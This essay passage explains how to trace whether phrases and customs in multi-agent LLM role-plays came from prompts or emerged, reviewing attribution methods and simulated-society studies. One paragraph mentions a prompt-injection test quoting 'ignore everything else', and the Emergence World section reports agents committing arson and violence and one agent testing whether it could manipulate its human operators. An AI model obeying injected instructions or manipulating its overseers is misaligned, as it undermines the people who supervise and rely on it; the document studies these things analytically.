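The comparison has to be with the same model's writing, because models have verbal habits of their own. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "testament to" 222 times per million words in English text from language models and 7 times per million in a comparable human collection, a roughly thirtyfold excess that appeared in models from different companies. Measured against human writing, a habit like this would look like a planted phrase. *Antislop* (2025) compares models with human text because its purpose is to find and remove such overused wording.

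The unrelated role-plays should also resemble the harbour-town one in genre and instructions. *Antislop* notes that overused wording differs between creative and professional writing. A collection of space adventures might understate how often "tally" turns up in port stories, because fishermen tally their catch. General style instructions need to match as well. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that telling models to avoid clichés left their repetition largely intact or made it worse, in one case raising the measured concentration from 32.5% to 53.8%.

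Each "tally" in the messages also makes the next one more likely, so the 180 uses are not independent pieces of evidence. Counting the runs in which the word appears would be better, but the observer has only one run of the harbour town.

### Following the phrase from agent to agent

The keeper is the first to say "tally", at turn 9, and all five agents use it by turn 22. The word probably did spread from the keeper's sheet to the other agents, but the keeper saying it first is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If all five agents speak in every turn, the forty turns average 1,500 words each, so the agents had produced about 13,500 words by the end of turn 9. At the ordinary rate of one "tally" per 10,000 words, there was a 74% chance that at least one of them would have said it by then. If the sheet made no difference and the agents spoke equally often, the keeper would say it first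 one time in five.

For each of the other four agents, the investigator finds the first use of "tally" in the logs and searches the messages and memories that agent had received up to then. If the word appears there, the agent could have picked it up from them. If it does not, the agent did not get it from the others, and the investigator has to look for a source common to all the agents, such as the setting text or the model's training.

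Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, traced first uses on a much larger scale, using three weeks of posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had posted, treated the earliest post containing each phrase as its origin, and ordered the later posts by time. They counted 10,323 such cascades. They acknowledge that the method misses ideas that agents repeated in different words.

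The method can also find spread where there was none. If a thousand agents read the same instruction file and each quotes a line from it, the method will identify the first agent to post the line as its source. Running on the same model could have a similar effect, and the archive doesn't record which model each agent used. Yee and Koh also tested whether agents became more likely to adopt a phrase the more often they met it. One analysis found that they did, though each further exposure had less effect, while another associated each further exposure with a 47% lower rate of adoption. These results are hard to explain as simple copying.

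Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook communities and found that their vocabularies grew further apart over 18 weeks. Long-standing members hardly changed how they wrote, but newcomers arrived already resembling the community they joined, and those who fitted in stayed active longer. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally can't separate such sorting from influence. On Moltbook, an agent's system prompt sets its interests and manner, so two agents may share a community and a phrase because their owners wrote similar prompts.

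### Words that were not in the prompt

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, made an early attempt to separate supplied words from new ones before following them between agents. They placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and none had a personality or memories at the start. At each of 100 steps, an agent wrote a message to any others within five squares, summarised its situation and chose a move. Its prompts contained its name, position and last summary. The prompts for messages and summaries also included whatever its neighbours had just sent.

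The researchers began with each agent's most frequent words, but recognised that these might come from the prompt, although "hill" and "cave system" did not. Since the grid was empty, they counted any word about features or objects in the environment as a hallucination. They gave GPT-4o this definition and the agents' messages, and had it pick out such words. They then plotted where and when "cave", "hill", "treasure" and "trees" appeared. Each word spread mainly among agents close enough to exchange messages.

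Hashtags spread too. Agent 0 used "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition" at step 1. Agent 1, which was nearby, began using them, and so did Agent 8 when it joined the group. When the researchers set the message range to zero, hashtags died out quickly, which is decent evidence that exchanging messages kept them going.

The origin of the words is less clear. Every prompt supplied the agent's name, so only its use as a hashtag in "#agent0" was new. The definition of a hallucination covers things in the landscape, so it excludes an invented custom, rule or greeting. It would not count the alliance with a "hybrid decision-making system" that Agent 0's summary describes by step 100, although this is arguably a more interesting invention than a hill. It would probably have excluded "The tally holds" as well.

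Takata and colleagues also don't mention giving GPT-4o the prompts to compare with the messages. They rely on their definition instead, which fails for any landscape word that was in the prompts. "Field" was probably one, because at step 1 Agent 0 described a 50 by 50 field with edges that wrap around, details it could hardly have guessed. The word may also have led to other landscape words through semantic leakage, since a field that someone is exploring readily suggests hills and trees, even if neither is in the prompt.

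The messages that Takata and colleagues print in an appendix contain other inventions, including a hidden bunker and a water source, that are not among the four plotted words. Four examples can't show how many inventions died out immediately. The caption also attributes the first "cave" message to Agent 2, but its writer begins by introducing itself as Agent 4. Either the caption is wrong or the model used another agent's name, so a trace should rely on the sender recorded by the software.

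Agent 9 often wrote about a "cave system", yet the researchers report that it was near other agents only at the first step, three steps before "cave" first appeared. If both reports describe the same run, Agent 9 probably came up with the cave idea on its own. That would not be surprising, since the agents were copies of one model with nearly identical prompts. But a message from step 19 mentions a suggestion by Agent 9, so the printed record isn't entirely consistent, and only the full logs could settle the question.

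### Checking a companion's account of itself

In September 2026, Ikeda and Ishikawa published an audit that compared what Lita claimed about itself with the records of what its software had done. Nine colleagues had used Lita for about a month. Its memory had three layers: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and notes about itself, which were supposed to form a story of how it was changing.

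Claude Opus 4.6 used those notes to draft a self-portrait and seven statements about Lita's character, which the first author revised. The nine colleagues rated how well the statements matched the Lita they had met, and answered questions about its memory and their relationship with it. The researchers then checked the claims where possible against the source code and the log of everything written to memory, and classed each as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

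| Claim | Users' response | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to sound and rhythm | 72.2% of the scale | Sound words in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages |
| Remembered past conversations | 66.7% of the scale | All 253 stored facts survived |
| Understood my interests | 50.0% of the scale | Of 402 observations about users, 106 survived and none ever gained confidence |
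| Changed through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | None of 184 notes about itself was ever combined with another |

A reader could have checked the claim about sound against the transcript, but could not have learned there that two of the three layers had never accumulated anything. Lita kept writing fluently, and users noticed when it remembered something but couldn't see which observations it had discarded. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the user who wrote to it most, and 10 of 15 for the user who wrote least. Ikeda and Ishikawa leave open whether Lita came to understand its users, or to change, in some other way. The questionnaire was anonymous, so they couldn't compare a person's answers with that person's logs.

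The fault was in a text search that the software used to avoid storing repeated notes. It split the new note and an old one at the spaces and looked for three words in common. Lita's notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each note as one long word. By that measure, none of the 1,225 pairs of notes left at the end shared a word. An investigator tracing a phrase with the same method would find no matches and might conclude that the phrase wasn't in the prompt. Searching first for a sentence known to be in the prompt would expose the problem.

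The logs also contained candidate thoughts that Lita never sent. Its software generated 57,038 of them and sent 441 on its own initiative. A phrase can therefore appear in an agent's private text long before it appears in a public message, and a search of only the public messages would then date its first use too late.

Ikeda and Ishikawa at first mistook planted words for the model's own style. Of Lita's 184 notes about itself, 99.5% began with one of two stock phrases, and 85.3% ended with a phrase that translates as "I realized". They withdrew their explanation after reading the prompt that asked for the notes, which offered those two openings as examples and asked Lita to record what it had "noticed". The model may still have tended to use such phrases, but the notes are no longer evidence of this.

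### What a match leaves open

A match shows that a source was available to the model, but not that it caused the phrase. Liu and colleagues give an example from *OLMoTrace* in which a model wrote a Tolkien-style story and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction in the training data. They warn against treating such a document as the cause of the output. The same words may appear in many other documents, and a model could produce such an ordinary sentence without any of them.

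Finding no match doesn't rule out the prompt either, since a sheet about the drowned could have suggested bells without mentioning them. Nor does it rule out the training data. *OLMoTrace* can search all 4.6 trillion training tokens of one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, but most companies don't release their training data, so outsiders can't run that search on their models.

The keeper's sheet is the most likely source of "tally" in the harbour town. But the model also uses the word about once in every 10,000 words without such a sheet, and a chance use at turn 9 could have spread in the same way.

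## Testing a phrase by removing or swapping the planted words

An investigator can test whether the keeper would have said "tally" anyway by changing the keeper's sheet, rerunning the town from turn one, and counting how often the greeting comes back. The Leak-Rate experiments did this with single sentences, comparing completions with and without the mention of koalas. A role-play needs more care because one clause on a sheet can affect several behaviours and each run goes differently.

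### Four edits to a character sheet

Ablation means running the same set-up with one piece of the seed material removed. Here the investigator deletes "keeps the tally of the drowned" and changes nothing else. If "tally" greetings become rare, they depended on that clause. But the deletion removes the word "tally", the duty of keeping count and the mention of the drowned together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

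Swapping a word is a more specific test than removing it. If "ledger" replaces "tally" in the keeper's sheet, the keeper now "keeps the ledger of the drowned", and someone in the town still counts the dead. If the agents then start greeting each other with "the ledger holds", the word in the greeting came from the sheet. This is usually the most informative edit, because a software fault could make "tally" disappear but wouldn't put "ledger" in its place.

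A paraphrase such as "counts the people lost at sea" keeps the meaning but drops the word "tally". If the model still uses "tally", the meaning alone was enough to produce it, which would be semantic leakage.

As a control, the investigator finally changes a detail about the keeper elsewhere in the sheet, from "mends nets on the east quay" to "sells rope on the east quay". Any edit shifts the model's probabilities a little, and this one shows how much the greeting varies after an unrelated edit. A deletion also shortens the prompt, so it should be compared with deleting an unrelated clause of the same length.

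| Edit to the keeper's sheet | If "tally" greetings stay common | If "tally" greetings become rare |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the clause | Something else can supply the word | The town needed the clause, for its word or its meaning |
| Swap "tally" for "ledger" | The word has another source | The sheet supplied the word, especially if "ledger" greetings appear |
| Reword the clause without "tally" | The idea is enough to bring in the word | The exact word was needed |
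| Change an unrelated clause | The greeting survives ordinary edits | Almost any edit disturbs the greeting, so the other results mean little |

Each version needs many runs because the software draws every token at random. A single pair of transcripts, one with the clause and one without, can look convincing but is very weak evidence. Suppose the greeting appears in 62% of runs with or without the clause. An investigator who runs the town once each way will still see the greeting only in the run with the clause 24% of the time (0.62 × 0.38).

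### Fifty runs of each version

The investigator first defines a fixed greeting, for instance as the same opening phrase from at least three agents in at least five turns. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each transcript then applies the definition, with "tally" and "ledger" blanked out because either word would reveal the version. The count excludes the transcript that started the inquiry, since the observer picked it for its greeting.

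In the invented results, a "tally" greeting appears in 31 of 50 runs with the original sheet (62%) and in 1 of 50 after the swap (2%). The usual approximate 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With rates of 0.62 and 0.02, the difference is 60 percentage points. With 50 runs of each version, the square root is about 0.071, which gives an interval of about 46 to 74 points. The formula is rough when a count is as low as 1, but a method designed for small counts gives 44 to 72, which leads to the same conclusion.

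A "ledger" greeting appears in 27 of the swapped runs and in none of the originals, so the word came from the sheet. The model occasionally uses "tally" without any sheet, but if those chance uses had been producing the greeting, "tally" greetings would have continued after the swap.

It is harder to judge whether the clause led to the practice of using a fixed greeting. Some fixed greeting, whatever its words, appears in 34 of the 50 original runs and 29 of the 50 runs with the clause deleted, a difference of 10 percentage points with an interval of about −9 to 29. The clause might account for a good share of the greetings or for none of them. If its true effect were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 360 runs of each version.

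Still, 29 runs produced a fixed greeting without the clause, so the practice doesn't depend on it. That part of the claim of an emergent ritual stands for now, but the setting text or the model's training could still be encouraging greetings, and each would need its own test. To test whether the greeting spreads through the keeper's messages, the investigator would leave the sheets unchanged and stop those messages from reaching the others, much as Takata and colleagues did when they set the message range to zero.

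### Two studies that rewrote the profiles

The harbour-town results are tidy because they are invented. Real edits tend to change more than the investigator intended, as happened in a study of shopping agents. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave a buyer agent a description of a consumer and had it shop for headphones. The six descriptions, from a graduate student to an audiophile, represented consumers who would pay between $50 and $500, but none stated a price. A second agent played the seller, and a third read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

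With 60 runs of each description, the estimates followed the intended prices with a slope of 1.00 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.05), meaning that the estimate rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the intended price. In a comparison where the prompt gave the buyer a dollar budget to keep secret, the slope was only 0.21.

The descriptions contained phrases such as "every dollar matters", so the buyer might just have been passing money words along. To check, Alavi and Nozari rewrote all six descriptions without financial vocabulary. The slope fell to 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91), and they conclude that part of the signal came from the money words and the rest from other details.

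They describe the rewrites as preserving occupation and life stage, but several of the consumers changed. A recent graduate in a first job became a nursing student who works part-time as a barista, and the audiophile became a retired recording engineer with electrostatic loudspeakers. The drop of 0.15 therefore reflects both the loss of the money words and the new jobs and possessions, and the loudspeakers may well have made up for some of the missing words. The main conclusion probably still holds, since 0.85 is far from zero.

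Paraphrasing the instructions around the descriptions made almost no difference (slopes of 0.99 and 1.00), but writing new descriptions had a larger effect. Descriptions of a music enthusiast, an investment analyst and an audio engineer were all meant to suggest a $300 buyer, yet they led to average estimates of $386, $290 and $480. Running one description sixty times can't reveal this, because it measures only how much the model varies when the wording stays the same. When Alavi and Nozari also allowed for the choice of wording, the interval around the slope widened to 0.93 to 1.09. In the harbour town, the equivalent precaution is to swap in "register" and "roll" as well as "ledger", in case one of them suits a greeting unusually well.

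In another check, they removed the buyer's job, possessions and mentions of money from the finished conversations, and the slope was still 0.93. They conclude that the signal lies in how the agent shops. That is a little too strong, because some of the edited opening lines still ask for something "reasonably priced". But if it is even partly right, a description can steer what an agent does without any of its words appearing in the dialogue, and a text search would miss that. A practice can likewise come from the seed material without repeating its words.

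Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, first as a form with 28 fields and then as continuous prose with the same content. Five open models played the characters in PersonaGym, an interview with one character at a time, and CoSER, an 18-turn scene with three characters. GPT-4o scored the results.

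Changing the format had little effect on the scores. PersonaGym averages, nearly all between 4.3 and 4.8, changed by at most 0.07 (the paper's text gives 0.03, but its results include the larger gap). CoSER averages changed by at most 2.49 points, rising for some models and falling for others. Swapping personal details between famous and unknown characters also had little effect. Rewriting moral characters as immoral ones lowered the scores by up to 0.82 on PersonaGym and 22.17 on CoSER. Because the other edits did so little, editing alone is unlikely to explain this large drop.

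The drop may still include some damage from the rewriting itself. Qwen3-235B lost 22.17 points, but it scored only 8.40 points lower on characters who were immoral to begin with than on moral ones. The rewritten villains may have been more extreme than the ordinary ones, or their profiles may no longer have been coherent. Rewriting the same fields without changing the character's morals would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the moral change. The scores also measure how well a model plays a part, not how often it repeats the profile's words.

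Jun and colleagues built a method to improve how models play villains. At each token, the software computes the model's scores with the full profile and again with the immoral fields removed, then adds the difference to the full-profile scores, which doubles the influence of those fields. For immoral characters played by Qwen3-8B, the rating for fidelity to the profile rose from 6.39 to 14.38. The fields had already been pulling the output towards the character, but weakly, which the researchers attribute to the later rounds of training that make models helpful and harmless. If removing planted words has only a small effect, training may therefore be suppressing their influence.

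### Scoring every sentence of the prompt

Fifty runs of the original town and four edited versions come to 250 runs, or about 15 million words, and they test only one clause. Context attribution scores all parts of the prompt for their contribution to one output, at much lower cost. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out the method that later work usually takes as its starting point:

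1. Split the prompt into sentences, and pick the passage of output to explain.
2. Remove a random set of the sentences, giving each an even chance of staying. Do this at least 32 times, with a new random set each time.
3. For each cut-down prompt, compute the probability that the model would have produced the original passage. The model doesn't write anything new.
4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, which suits a linear model.
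5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences stayed in. A penalty called LASSO sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the scores.

The fitted model has the form

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v is 1 for a sentence that stayed and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose the keeper has just said "the", and the probability of "tally" as the next word is 20% when the clause is in the prompt and 0.2% when it isn't. The log-odds are −1.4 and −6.2, so if no other sentence matters, the clause gets a weight of 4.8.

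With the penalty, the method needs few removals, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 removals to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica. The text had 98 sentences, so removing them one at a time would have taken 98 removals.

The ContextCite paper measures the accuracy of its scores in two ways. The first removes the highest-scoring sentences and records how far the probability of the passage falls. The second removes new random sets of sentences and uses rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to check whether the scores put the effects in the right order. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tested, including removing sentences one at a time and using the model's raw attention weights.

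They also tested ContextCite on prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document for the model to read. It ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. Of their tests, this is the most similar to a search for planted words, but "ignore everything else" has a much more obvious effect on a model than a line about the drowned.

### Cheaper methods and their accuracy

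ContextCite has to repeat the removals for every new passage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which does the removals in advance on training examples. It uses the results to learn a coefficient for each attention head, which reflects how well that head's weights predict the effect of removing text. To explain a new passage, AT2 only has to combine attention weights that the model computed while writing it. The paper reports accuracy similar to that of methods that repeat the removals every time, with several times less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster ways to approximate one-at-a-time removal. One of them uses a smaller model in place of the original, but the scores become less faithful as the replacement gets smaller.

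TracLLM searches long prompts for the text that matters most, and TokenShapley scores individual tokens. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested both alongside ContextCite and AttriBoT on three open models. They used the rank-correlation measure and added one based on whether the model answers correctly. For the added measure, they took the highest-scoring segment of text and found what share of the context's benefit it gave on its own, and what share disappeared when they removed it. They combined the two shares into a score where 1 is perfect.

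| Method | Predicting the effect of removals (rank correlation) | Finding the segment that a right answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 to 0.94 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.30 |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, but the contrast is large. Trinh and colleagues point out that ContextCite fits its scores to much the same quantity that the rank correlation measures, so it was likely to do well there. The rank correlation column is more relevant for tracing a phrase, since the investigator wants to know what made the words likely, not whether they were correct. The other column is a reason not to treat the top-scoring sentence as the whole explanation.

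Their main experiment tested how overlap between the prompt and the training data affects attribution. They fine-tuned each model on texts that supplied half of the segments in its prompts, and ran the attribution methods before and after. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after fine-tuning, because removing a segment matters less once the model has learned its content. When the researchers used the scores to guess whether a segment's content had been in the fine-tuning data, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

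A low score for the keeper's clause therefore doesn't prove that the clause had no effect, because a model trained on many sea stories may produce "tally" with little prompting. Swapping in a made-up word can avoid this problem. If the keeper "keeps the vorrel of the drowned" and the town says "the vorrel holds", the word can't have come from training. But a nonsense word stands out, so it may spread more easily than "tally" did.

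None of these four methods has a guarantee of accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove one for estimating the effect of removing each part of a prompt on its own. Their algorithm reduces the model's attention to many parts at once, by random amounts, and works out those effects from the responses. The number of model evaluations depends on the desired accuracy, not the prompt's length. It grows as √(ln(1/ε))/ε for an error of size ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. The proof assumes that joint effects shrink quickly as more parts of the prompt combine. They checked this on a single prompt with 12 passages, using a model with one billion parameters, and call the experiments "extremely minimal". They also say that removing each passage in turn may be faster for a prompt that short.

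### From the latest message back to the sheet

By turn 30, every agent has read "tally" many times. An attribution method applied to that turn will probably give its highest scores to recent messages and very low scores to the keeper's sheet. These scores are accurate for turn 30, since the speaker would still say "tally" without the sheet, but they don't show where the town first got the word.

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this failure provenance collapse. In one of their examples, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution scored the previous turn highest, although that turn confirmed a cancellation and didn't mention insurance. Their method, also called Tokengeist, traces the highest-scoring earlier turns to their own sources and repeats this until it reaches text supplied by a user or a system prompt.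 On customer-service and similar conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 11–38%, depending on the model, to 82–94%.

Language models wrote the answer key for that test. The authors reviewed the annotations of 100 of the 3,970 passages and settled a few disputed cases by hand, so the percentages partly measure agreement with other models. The improvement is large enough that it is hard to attribute to that agreement alone.

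Tokengeist was built for conversations with one assistant. In the harbour town, an investigator would also have to switch to the speaker's prompt at each step back. They might go from the greeting at turn 30 to a message at turn 22, load that speaker's prompt as it stood then, find the keeper's message from turn 9, and then reach the clause in the keeper's sheet.

### Redundant cues

An ablation can also come out negative because the prompt contains the same cue twice. Suppose the keeper's starting memories include "I wrote up the tally again last night". If an investigator deletes only this memory or only the clause from the sheet, the greeting still appears because the other cue remains. Testing each deletion separately would therefore lead the investigator to wrongly rule out both sources.

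In Trinh and colleagues' comparison, the segment that ContextCite ranked highest with Qwen3-32B gave 57% of the context's benefit on its own, but removing it reduced that benefit by only 7% because the other segments could supply the same information.

Removing random sets of sentences helps, since both cues will be missing about a quarter of the time. But a linear model can't represent the fact that either cue is enough. Suppose the outcome is 1 with either cue or both, and 0 with neither. Removing one cue at a time gives each a score of 0. A linear fit to the four combinations gives each 0.5, which is more useful, but it also predicts 0.25 with neither cue and 1.25 with both. Liaw and colleagues name such interactions as a weakness of fitted models. Their method estimates the effect of one-at-a-time removal, so even a precise estimate would give both cues a score near zero.

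The investigator can run four versions of the town: with both cues, with only the clause, with only the memory, and with neither. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical with more than a few suspected cues, so it makes sense to start by deleting every mention of "tally" at once. If the greeting still appears, none of those mentions was necessary. If it disappears, the investigator can put them back one at a time.

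### Long runs

Early accidents strongly affect a long role-play. Suppose two runs start from the same sheet. In one, the keeper says "tally" at turn 3 and the others pick it up. In the other, a storm interrupts the keeper, somebody makes a remark about the lighthouse, and by turn 20 the townspeople greet people with that remark instead. The longer a run goes on, the more its outcome depends on such accidents, and the more runs it takes to see the effect of one clause in the sheet.

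Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same series of random draws, but it doesn't solve this. Swapping one word changes the probabilities, so the same draws can select different tokens, and the two conversations then diverge. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but it leaves only one run for each version, and a trivial edit may change that run completely.

A better option is to save the town's state at the end of turn 8, just before the keeper's first "tally", and run turn 9 fifty times with the original clause and fifty times with the edited one. Both sets share the same history, so the comparison takes little compute and is much less noisy. However, the clause has already influenced the first eight turns, and one turn can't show whether the word would have become a greeting, so testing that still requires full runs.

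### Models behind a company's service

If an investigator runs the original town in March and the swapped one in June, the company may have updated the model in between. The investigator should run all versions in the same period and in mixed order, so that any update affects them about equally, and should record the model's dated version where the company gives one. If the original sheet produced the greeting in 31 of 50 runs before and produces it in only 12 of 50 now, the earlier counts can't serve as the baseline. The transcript that first drew attention may be even older, and then even a perfect experiment tests the current model and only suggests what the old one did.

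Context attribution is harder to apply to these services. ContextCite needs the probability of a passage that the investigator supplies, and AT2 needs attention weights, which companies seldom provide. A different model can do the scoring instead. Tokengeist can use an open model to analyse a transcript that a closed one produced, and Tang and colleagues found the same gain from tracing back step by step. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a local model with 181 million parameters that scores the sentences of a prompt using only input and output text, and applies it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini among others.

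Scores from a substitute model are best for choosing what to test. The substitute may rank the keeper's clause first because the clause and the greeting share a word, which a text search would have found anyway. The word swap needs only replies from the company, so an investigator can run it on the closed model itself.

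## Simulated societies read against their prompts

Researchers who build simulated societies seldom rerun them with a line of the prompt removed, but many publish their prompts. A reader can compare the prompts with the reported behaviour and work out which part of an emergence claim the design could support: the wording, the practice or the spread.

### A party planted in one agent

In Generative Agents, their 2023 simulated town, Park and colleagues deliberately planted two pieces of news. They gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of throwing a Valentine's Day party at her café, and another, Sam Moore, a plan to run for mayor. At first, no other agent knew about either. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents and found that 13 knew about the party and 8 about the candidacy. They then checked each agent's memory for the conversation that had supplied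 the news, to exclude agents who had just agreed with the question.

This design supports the claim that news spread between agents. Isabella had the party plan from the start, but the twelve other agents who knew about it could only have heard from someone in the town. The evidence that agents acted on what they heard is weaker. Five of the twelve agents Isabella invited came without being instructed to, but this was one run of one town.

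Park and colleagues also report that agents asked each other out on dates to the party. Maria, for example, asked Klaus, but her character description already gave her a crush on him. The agent came up with the invitation, but its romantic interest in Klaus came from that description.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the town and the task as well. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent could use a memory store and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. The agent's output then became part of the input to the next cycle.

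Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent set itself a project and worked through it, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. He calls the patterns spontaneous and says the self-referential text appeared without prompting towards it.

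He prints the full system prompt, apart from technical notes on the tools. The prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and says it can do what it wants, exists in cycles, and must choose for itself what to explore. The prompt doesn't mention consciousness, identity or philosophy.

Some agents repeated the prompt's wording. One o3 agent set itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", and an Opus agent wondered whether it had a "cycle-based" form of consciousness. In a Gemini 2.5 Pro run, the wording came from the operator. When the agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic, and the operator later supplied examples at its request. By the fifth cycle, the agent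 was describing its tools as "simple rules" and its own reasoning as "emergent behavior". Someone reading only its later notes could easily mistake this for an idea the agent had reached alone.

Szeider also reports the "spontaneous emergence of structured reflection-planning loops" in every agent. His architecture passes each cycle's output to the next through a "reflection and plan" template, so the harness supplies this loop structure.

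The difference between models is on firmer ground, because GPT-5 and Opus received the same prompt and did different things with it. But three runs per model is a small number, and Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes runs of one model more alike than they would be at ordinary settings. (xAI's Grok 4 still managed to land in a different group each time, at temperature zero.)

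It is much less clear whether these models turn to self-examination by default. Most of the prompt is about the agent's own situation, so it offers few other topics. Szeider reports no run with another prompt. A useful test would still let the agent do anything, but replace the lines about cycles and memories with a few facts about, say, a botanical garden.

He did vary the context in one experiment. After the tenth cycle, he gave the history to a different model as if it were that model's own, and asked it to rate its experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5's ratings varied much less, from 1.0 to 3.7. So for some models, a striking self-description depends heavily on the text already in the prompt.

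An October 2026 study of play in agents raises a similar problem, because its SOUL.md file describes the agent as "naturally curious". Curious characters explore and tinker, so that line at least partly explains the agent's playful behaviour. The particular games it invents could still originate with the agent. To show that agents play by default, the experimenters would have to delete the line or change it to "naturally cautious", and see whether the play continues.

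### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, run for the company Emergence AI. The researchers ran five copies of a town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them vote, publish, hug, steal and set fire to buildings. They had to spend credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it reached zero.

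All five towns had the same ten characters, rules, tools and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own summary.

| Model running the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
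| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 352 |

The exact numbers are uncertain. Akkil and colleagues' per-agent violation counts for the mixed town add up to 237, and they don't explain why this differs from the total. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the contrast between the Claude and Grok towns.

The published material includes the system prompt template, the ten role descriptions, the town's five-article constitution, and the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and arson. Several behaviours that the researchers or the company highlight have close counterparts in this material.

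| What happened | What the prompts supplied | What the printed prompts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| On day one in the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on "stagnant" agents | Flora's role: push for taxes, track who is "stagnating", make doing nothing expensive | Whether the others would vote for it |
| In the Grok town, Anchor returned a punch and shouted about "complacency" | Anchor's role: "Complacency is the enemy", to be fought with "physical confrontations" among other means | Whether Anchor would really hit anyone |
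| Mira tested whether her billboard posts could manipulate the human operators | Mira's role: run social experiments and influence other agents | The choice of humans as subjects |
| In the mixed town, Lovely built a five-column monument to dead agents | Lovely's role: preserve history and create rituals; a tool for placing bricks | A monument, or any custom for the dead |
| The mixed town prepared to welcome "Lux v1.07", a resident who never existed | Names with version numbers, such as "Lovely v0.01"; a vote that can create new agents | The name Lux and its job as "Metabolic Auditor" |

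Akkil and colleagues say the agents of the Claude town "spontaneously" passed twelve measures on the first day, including the inaction tax. "Spontaneously" doesn't fit the tax, because Flora's role description contains the idea and much of the vocabulary. The other agents' quick ratification is a better candidate for emergence, since the prompt tells agents to weigh proposals critically and not to vote for everything.

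Mira's experiments on humans can be traced only partly to her prompt. Emergence AI presents them as an awareness of the simulation's limits that it "did not explicitly program". Her role included setting up trust tests and engineering interactions, but the text the researchers published contains no instruction to try these on the operators.

Lux is the strongest candidate for emergent wording. Neither the name nor the job title appears in the printed prompts, yet both spread widely. The town hall marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, Kade and Lovely published a welcome letter, and an agent registered a tool called "lux_v107_audit". No agent named Lux ever joined the town. The paper doesn't trace the name from its first speaker to the others, so finding out how it spread would require the logs.

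The prompt also encourages some of the behaviour that made headlines. Each agent has an "influence" level to maintain, and according to the prompt it can raise that level by writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted, or asserting dominance through punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting or hugging. The prompt then adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act and adds, "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". For a model playing a character, that reads more like a stage direction than a ban. Akkil and colleagues also list deception among the prohibited acts, but none of the prompts they print contains a rule against it.

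### The farewell to the permanent archive

The best-known episode concerns Mira and Flora, who declared themselves romantic partners, burned public buildings and fell out. Mira then cast the deciding vote for her own removal from the town. In his May 2026 opinion column *What can five chaotic virtual societies teach us about AI procurement risk?*, Copeland quotes her parting message to Flora: "See you in the permanent archive." He says it came from long-term autonomy, not from any initial prompt.

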